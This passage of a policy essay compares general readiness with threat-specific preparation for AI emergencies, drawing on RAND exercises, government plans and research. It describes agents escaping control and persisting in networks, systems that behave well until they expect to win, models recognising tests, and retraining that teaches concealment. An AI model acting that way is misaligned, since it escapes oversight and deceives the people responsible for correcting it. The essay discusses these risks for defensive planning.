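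Countries may also wait for one another to pay, but a large country can gain by going first. Glennerster, Snyder and Tan estimate that the United States would gain $61 billion from its own vaccine programme, even if no other country joined. Whether the same holds for AI emergencies depends on how much of the damage would occur in the country that paid.

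## The dispute over general readiness and threat-specific preparation

Experts disagree about what kind of preparation governments should fund. Some favour general readiness, while others favour preparing for particular threats. A third group thinks both approaches rely too much on responding, because the worst AI disaster might leave nobody able to respond.

### The case for general readiness

Emergency managers have practised general readiness for decades, calling it all-hazards planning. A flood, an explosion and an epidemic have different causes but create many of the same tasks, such as taking charge, warning the public, treating the injured and restoring services. A country can therefore build those abilities once and use them for all three. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) uses a list of 32 core capabilities, according to *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and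 colleagues, 2024).

All-hazards planners still use scenarios of particular dangers to choose general tools. In its national risk assessment, FEMA asks which realistic threats would be hardest to manage, what damage they would do, and which capabilities the country would therefore need.

AI emergencies may not fit a system built around older hazards. The Strategist's *China has an AI crisis plan. Australia should, too* (2026) criticises Australia's decision to handle AI incidents within its existing crisis framework, which gives each kind of hazard its own leadership and national plan. The closest existing category is a cyber incident, meaning one that affects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of systems or data. A chatbot that helps someone make a biological weapon affects none of these. If officials treated the case as a cyber incident, they would call the wrong experts and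 follow the wrong plan.

But the article's remedy is also fairly general. It recommends one AI crisis plan covering misuse, loss of control and unforeseen incidents, and recommends that officials get to know developers and data-centre operators before a crisis. FEMA's record suggests a different problem, which is that a country may list a capability without having it in practice. Wasil and colleagues note that the agency's 2023 preparedness report found significant gaps in areas including planning, training, exercises and coordination.

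The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the theoretical case for general readiness in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He contrasted anticipation, which means predicting and preventing particular dangers, with resilience, the ability to cope with unexpected dangers once they appear and to learn from them. He argued that people predict dangers badly and waste most of what they spend preparing for a danger that never arrives, but that they can redirect knowledge, wealth and flexible organisations to whatever does arrive. He still favoured anticipation when people could predict a danger well and knew what to do about it.

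A society that relies on resilience lets the first harm happen, which is bad for patients in the first hospital that criminals attack. Wildavsky answered that prevention harms people too, because money spent on imaginary dangers isn't available for real ones, and because a society that blocks a risky technology also loses whatever safety it would have brought. His answer is reasonable for harms that a society can survive and learn from.

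Jackson's *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026) applies a similar argument to AI. He starts from the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that small failures in a complex system with tightly connected parts can combine in unforeseen ways, so some accidents will happen however good the safety devices are. Companies are now adding unpredictable agents to such systems. Jackson concludes that a country that recovers cheaply from AI accidents may gain more from AI in the long run than a country that adopts it first. His argument mainly concerns incidents short of a national catastrophe, though their costs could add up.

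In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and that people will remain in control of it. They think nobody can estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe well enough to justify drastic restrictions. They therefore prefer policies that would help under many different futures, such as incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They oppose limiting powerful AI to a few companies, because everyone would then depend on those companies' defences.

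Narayanan and Kapoor also want many defences to be placed outside the model. A request to a model for a persuasive email often doesn't show whether the user is a marketer or a fraudster, but an email provider can see where the message came from and how many people received it. The provider's filter also works against fraudsters who use an open-weight model.

The 2026 agent incidents cast some doubt on Narayanan and Kapoor's first premise. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing, which shows that a technology that spreads slowly among customers can still do harm quickly from inside a developer's own systems. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that Hugging Face used ordinary security measures to cut the agents off, although the agents kept working inside OpenAI's network for days afterwards.

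Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, makes an argument that relies less on slow adoption. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she observes that only a few companies can afford to build the first model with a dangerous ability, but that the cost of matching it then falls quickly. Governments can't stop the ability from spreading forever, but they have an interval, which she calls an adaptation buffer, to prepare for a world where many people have it.

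For hacking, AISI's figures suggest a buffer of four to seven months, which is long enough to repair many software flaws but not to replace a hospital's old equipment. Governments could gain some time by forecasting an ability before any model has it, and even a partial defence would help. Toner's argument also supports both sides of the dispute, because the testing that reveals a new ability is general, but the work needed during the buffer, such as repairing software or improving the screening of DNA orders, depends on the threat.

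### The case for preparing threat by threat

Supporters of threat-specific preparation can point out that Moderna's vaccine platform depended in 2020 on earlier research into a related coronavirus. By the same reasoning, a general AI safeguard is of little use without knowledge of the particular danger.

The amount of threat-specific knowledge required varies. Peng and colleagues' classifier needed only one example of each kind of jailbreak, and a developer might find such examples in its logs during the emergency. But engineers writing rules about biological weapons need experts who can tell a dangerous question from a student's homework question, and it would be reckless to wait for an attack to get examples.

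A stronger reason to prepare for particular threats is that some defences have to be physical. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, attributes AI-related biological risk to the combination of AI models, biological datasets and the equipment that turns a digital design into a physical product. Each is useful by itself, and defenders can intervene at any of the three. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) describes a proposal to limit access to the datasets most open to misuse to legitimate scientists. Companies that screen DNA orders can intervene at the last stage, since a terrorist with perfect instructions from an open-weight model still has to obtain the material.

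The equivalent for cyberattacks is repairing software before attackers can use a new model to break into it. Developers can help by giving a model to defenders first, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.

These defences also have gaps. Wasil and colleagues warn that AI could help people design pathogens that screening might miss because their genetic sequences differ from those of known weapons. A software repair fixes only a flaw that somebody has found and protects only the hospitals that install it. Defenders can partly compensate by using several layers, so that disease surveillance may still catch an outbreak if screening fails.

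Part of the dispute arises because people call a measure "general" if it works against either many kinds of harm or many models and attackers, and few measures do both.

| Measure | Kinds of harm it covers | Models it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring an earlier version | Any harm that the earlier version doesn't cause | Models the developer still controls |
| Retrained classifier | Any harm that engineers can describe with rules or examples | Models whose operators install it |
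| Screening of DNA orders | Engineered pathogens made from ordered DNA | Any model, or none |
| Repair of a software flaw | Attacks that use that flaw | Any model, or none |
| Offline copies of hospital records | Any loss of the records | Any model, or none |

Repairing the software would protect the hospitals even if the attackers switched models, but it would not help with the misread invoices. The offline copies come closest to being general in both senses, though they protect only one thing.

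The third argument for specific preparation is that people can't rehearse a response to an unspecified emergency. Participants in a drill need to know what has happened before they can decide whom to call, and a bad assumption in a vague plan can go unnoticed for years. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends testing policies against detailed stories about the future. For instance, someone who proposes an international AI agreement may forget that the signatories would probably look for ways to break out of it. Writing down what each country does next makes that harder to overlook.

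Staff who rehearse only one scenario may prepare too narrowly. Planners can reduce that risk by varying the scenarios and hiding the cause of the emergency from participants, as RAND has done. Rich Girven of RAND describes the goal of its exercises as preparedness rather than prediction. On that view, a scenario is useful even if it never happens, because it shows which decisions people would have to make and which tools they would need.

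### Disasters that leave no second attempt

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Existential Risks* (2002) that societies cannot rely mainly on responding to an existential disaster, one that would wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Societies usually learn safety by trial and error, as when engineers change their designs after a bridge collapses. Nobody could use the lessons of an existential disaster, so people have to foresee the danger and prevent it.

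This is almost impossible to deny under Bostrom's definition. The disagreement is over whether AI could cause such a disaster and whether there would be usable warnings first.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that developers may get only one attempt at controlling an AI system strong enough to overpower people. Developers can safely test their methods only on weaker systems. Those methods must then work on the first system that is strong enough, in conditions that no earlier test could fully reproduce. If the methods fail, the system can prevent anyone from correcting it. The two compare this with launching a space probe, which engineers can't bring back for repairs. They want governments to stop developers from building such systems.

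Their conclusion depends on the claims that current methods would give a very capable system goals its developers didn't intend, that methods that work on weaker systems would fail on stronger ones, and that the stronger system could resist every attempt to stop it. Narayanan and Kapoor dispute the last claim in particular, because they think people can limit a system's power even if they can't match its intelligence.

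The most common reply is that smaller incidents will come first. If AI systems improve gradually, some should misbehave while they are still too weak to succeed, and people can learn from those failures. The 2026 incidents support this, since companies and governments wrote new rules after them. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) called OpenAI's July disclosure a "warning shot" in the title of an article listed on the page for CNAS's *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025).

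Smaller incidents help only if people interpret them correctly, and OpenAI misread several warnings before the attack on Hugging Face. Developers can also make the problem worse if they respond by retraining a model in a way that teaches it to hide its bad behaviour.

A more basic problem is that weak systems may fail differently from strong ones. A system that attacks whenever it can will get caught early, but one that understands its position might behave well until it expects to win, making its good record misleading. Current models can already recognise some tests, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in Anthropic's blackmail scenario. There may also be little time between the warning and the disaster. In one of Wasil and colleagues' scenarios, an AI system that does AI research overtakes the best human scientists within a few days to a few months.

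Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, tries to answer the one-attempt argument without relying on warnings. He proposes response plans for cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly. Such plans are pointless where regaining control would be impossible, so in those cases he wants to change the surroundings in advance to make recovery possible, though still very costly. He argues that people don't have to outsmart a superhuman system if they rely on physical and mathematical limits that it can't get round. Examples include power stations that people can shut down by hand, and robots that obey only commands signed with a key stored in hardware.

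This is probably the best reply someone can make if they accept that the danger is real. But they would be conceding much of Bostrom's point, since engineers would have to install all of these protections before the emergency. Keys also can't remove the risk that a very capable system might persuade the person standing next to the switch.

Even if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that humanity gets only one attempt at a certain kind of AI system, their argument hardly applies to emergencies involving hospitals or misread invoices, which would leave plenty of people to respond and learn. A government could accept the argument as a reason to treat one threat differently and still build general capacity for the others.

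### How actual plans combine the two

People who write emergency plans for AI rarely choose one side. Wasil and colleagues examined how the US government would cope with three scenarios:

- A developer loses control of a system that is speeding up AI research.
- A foreign state steals the weights of a powerful model.
- A company publishes the weights of a model, and users find a way round its safeguards against helping with biological weapons.

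Only the first of the three scenarios has a real response plan. Within 48 hours, the government would halt the system's development, secure its weights, and bring together AI and national security experts. In the other two, the weights have already escaped. Wasil and colleagues doubt that response can do much in those cases, and they recommend putting most of the effort into prevention.

Their recommendations are still mostly general. The government would interview developers' employees regularly, place inspectors inside companies, staff a hotline with people who understand AI, and set up an emergency office. These measures could detect signs of any of the three threats. The office would then write a separate plan for each scenario and define the conditions for using it.

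Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) studied one threat, loss of control, for RAND in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*. They found no agreement on which abilities could lead to a loss of control, and no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response. Many of their proposals would also help with other threats, including mandatory reporting, regular training exercises, and fast, flexible containment measures. Even planners who start with one threat seem to recommend a good deal of general capacity.

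CNAS started with three general capacities for the US government: knowing what AI can do, changing policy quickly and responding to incidents. It also recommended contingency plans for particular scenarios. It rejected a wait-and-see approach because safeguards take time to develop, and because a disaster could turn the public against AI as nuclear accidents turned people against nuclear power. Members of Congress have heard similar advice. At a meeting on "no regrets" preparations described by the Federation of American Scientists (2026), participants including Bill Foster and Ted Lieu discussed misuse, the spread of dangerous models and loss of control together.

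The response Gruetzemacher recommends depends on the cause. If several AI systems spiral out of control by accident, he recommends circuit breakers, which stop the systems automatically and are easy to reset, like the halts that pause a falling stock market. For a system that deliberately resists people, he recommends escalating measures, from isolating particular computers to shutting down networks and, at worst, the power supply. Responders would have to remove the threat before lifting the restrictions, since a hidden copy could otherwise start again.

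Responders can't choose correctly unless they know whether the system is hostile. Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of his framework, and diagnosis was slow after AISI's July incident. In the first hours, responders might have to use a circuit breaker without knowing whether it was enough.

His most general proposal is to make supplies of food and medicine more secure, which would reduce the harm that responders themselves would cause by cutting off power. Leaders will hesitate to order a shutdown if people would then go without these supplies, so reducing the harm would make the decision easier. More secure supplies would also help in a storm or a war.

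China has added AI to its existing all-hazards system. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) explains that Chinese emergency law divides the handling of every emergency into prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. A national standards committee applied the same four phases to generative AI in guidelines it finalised in September 2025. The guidelines sort incidents into four levels of severity and ten categories, including AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with models.

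In February 2026 The Strategist called China the only country with a national plan for an AI crisis. But Zhang and colleagues say that China's AI rules mainly target harmful content and ordinary security problems, and that its preparation for catastrophes is underdeveloped. They want developers to commit in advance to specific safety measures for when a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. In effect, they would add threat-specific content to a general framework.

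| Plan | Parts that serve many threats | Parts that depend on the threat | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasil and colleagues | Interviews, inspectors, a hotline, an emergency office | A plan and triggers for each scenario | Few options once weights have escaped |
| Somani and colleagues | Reporting, training exercises, flexible containment | Warning signs of a loss of control | No agreed threshold for an emergency |
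| CNAS | Awareness, quick policymaking, incident response | Contingency plans for risk scenarios | Many US measures still need legal authority and money |
| Gruetzemacher | Secure supplies of food, medicine and power | Circuit breakers for accidents, escalation against hostile systems | Leaves out detection and verification |
| China's emergency system | Four phases and four levels of severity | Ten categories of incident | Little preparation for catastrophes |

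International agreements could combine general and threat-specific preparation in a way that looks more like a vaccine platform. Chatham House, a British foreign-affairs institute, suggests that states draft agreements before a crisis, with a fixed core that sets out the main obligations and how to enforce them, and other parts that negotiators can swap to suit what has happened. There is a precedent in environmental law, where a draft on phasing out certain refrigerant gases existed for years before countries were ready to adopt it in 2016. But states would have to agree on the core while they still felt safe, when they have least reason to compromise. Even a finished draft would depend on political will in the crisis.

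### What the exercises found

RAND has tested how officials might behave in an AI emergency. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four two-hour exercises that began in spring 2025. Participants played the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. They learned that a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and that nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that AI agents acting on their own had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world.

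The participants' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. They wanted to prepare for a possible conflict over Taiwan if China had launched the attack, but wanted China's help to lock down networks if a rogue AI agent had done it. They saw that the United States could hardly do both at once. This is a serious problem for general readiness, because a government with excellent tools may be unable to use them until it knows the cause.

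The participants did find some steps that made sense whoever was to blame. These included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. They also wanted backup systems for essential services, a response plan written before the crisis, and a way to analyse AI models quickly. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by the second half.

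*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger series about biology, with ten exercises and 119 participants. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while states and other groups race to obtain similar weapons. The participants disagreed about whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people most likely to misuse them. Their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning, which would not help against rogue agents in a power grid.

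Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) ran exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France with 15 to 20 senior officials in each, described in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional government-backed model called FlowGPT for cyberattacks. The officials had trouble deciding when an emergency had begun because they had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, and they spent time debating what they were facing when they could have been responding. They also had no independent way to assess the model and had to rely on what its developer told them.

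Halfway through, the organisers introduced an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards. The officials could then no longer control the danger through their influence over FlowGPT's developer, which left them in much the same position as responders to the hospital attack.

Participants in all three series wanted some of the same things, especially better information about the threat and plans made in advance. RAND intends to compare results across scenarios to find capabilities that are useful in several of them. That comparison could provide some of the most direct evidence yet on what general readiness should include.

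However, these exercises show how people make decisions, but they can't show whether the tools would work. Participants in the rogue-agent exercises asked for a way to counterattack the agents, but nobody had to build one. RAND may give future participants a tool that quickly identifies an attacker. Those exercises would show how officials might use such a tool, but engineers would still have to find out whether it is possible.

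The choice of participants also affects the findings. By RAND's count, 50 people took part in the four rogue-agent exercises, 17 of them current or former US officials and the rest analysts. One group of 12 contained a single official. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), from a separate RAND series, found that recommendations also depended on how much time participants thought they had to act.

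### Whether AI threats come in families

The prototype-pathogen strategy suggests a compromise in which planners prepare thoroughly for one representative of each family of threats and adapt that work when a related threat appears. This could work for AI only if AI threats also fall into families.

Viruses in the same family descend from a common ancestor and share parts of their structure, which is why the change to the MERS spike also worked on the new coronavirus. AI threats would form similarly useful families only if a defence developed against one threat worked on its relatives after a small change.

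Akash Wasil was doubtful about general-purpose preparation for AI emergencies in *Not Just (Computer) Viruses*, published in Georgetown Security Studies Review. He pointed out that all biological threats involve biological agents, which scientists understand fairly well. AI threats range from terrorists misusing a model to a model escaping control, and even experts don't understand how the most capable models work.

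The existing lists of AI threats don't look much like virus families either. The Strategist has three groups, based on whether the cause is malice, a loss of control or something unforeseen. The EU code has four: mass-casualty weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. China's guidelines have ten. A virus belongs to one family, but the attack on Hugging Face was a cyberattack, an accident during testing and arguably a loss of control. A developer also can't assume that the same fix will work on two events because both are cyberattacks.

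The evidence for families is better when they are defined more narrowly. Peng and colleagues' classifier protected better against close copies of a known jailbreak than against altered ones, roughly as one would expect if a family has close and distant relatives. But when Chen and colleagues' agents worked from a single test of a failure, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests of it, so two problems with the same name may need different remedies.

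For emergency planning, it may be more useful to group threats by what responders can do about them. Wasil and colleagues' second and third scenarios have different culprits and cause different harm, yet they call for nearly the same preparation because nobody can recall the weights. On this basis there might be four groups, each with its own drill:

1. The developer still controls the model, as with the payment agents. It could restore an old version for a small share of customers and measure how long that takes.
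2. Other people hold copies of the model, as in the hospital attack. A hospital could disconnect its network for a day and work from offline records.
3. An agent is moving between computers by itself. Cloud companies could try to find and stop a harmless test agent that has permission to move between their machines.
4. The harm needs a physical step, such as making a pathogen. Testers could place disguised but harmless orders with DNA suppliers to see which ones they catch.

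Drills like these would show whether the tools work and how long they take, which a discussion among officials would not. They would also help if the next emergency had an unfamiliar cause. A failure in medical scheduling could start differently from one in payments, but the developer would restore the earlier version in much the same way.

The four groups are a working guess, and an emergency could move from one to another. An agent that began on its developer's servers would move from the first group to the third as soon as it copied itself elsewhere. Planners would have to practise that handover too, because the developer's staff might be the only people who knew the agent had gone. Four groups may also be too few, because developers keep building AI systems with new abilities, which could create a threat that fits none of them.
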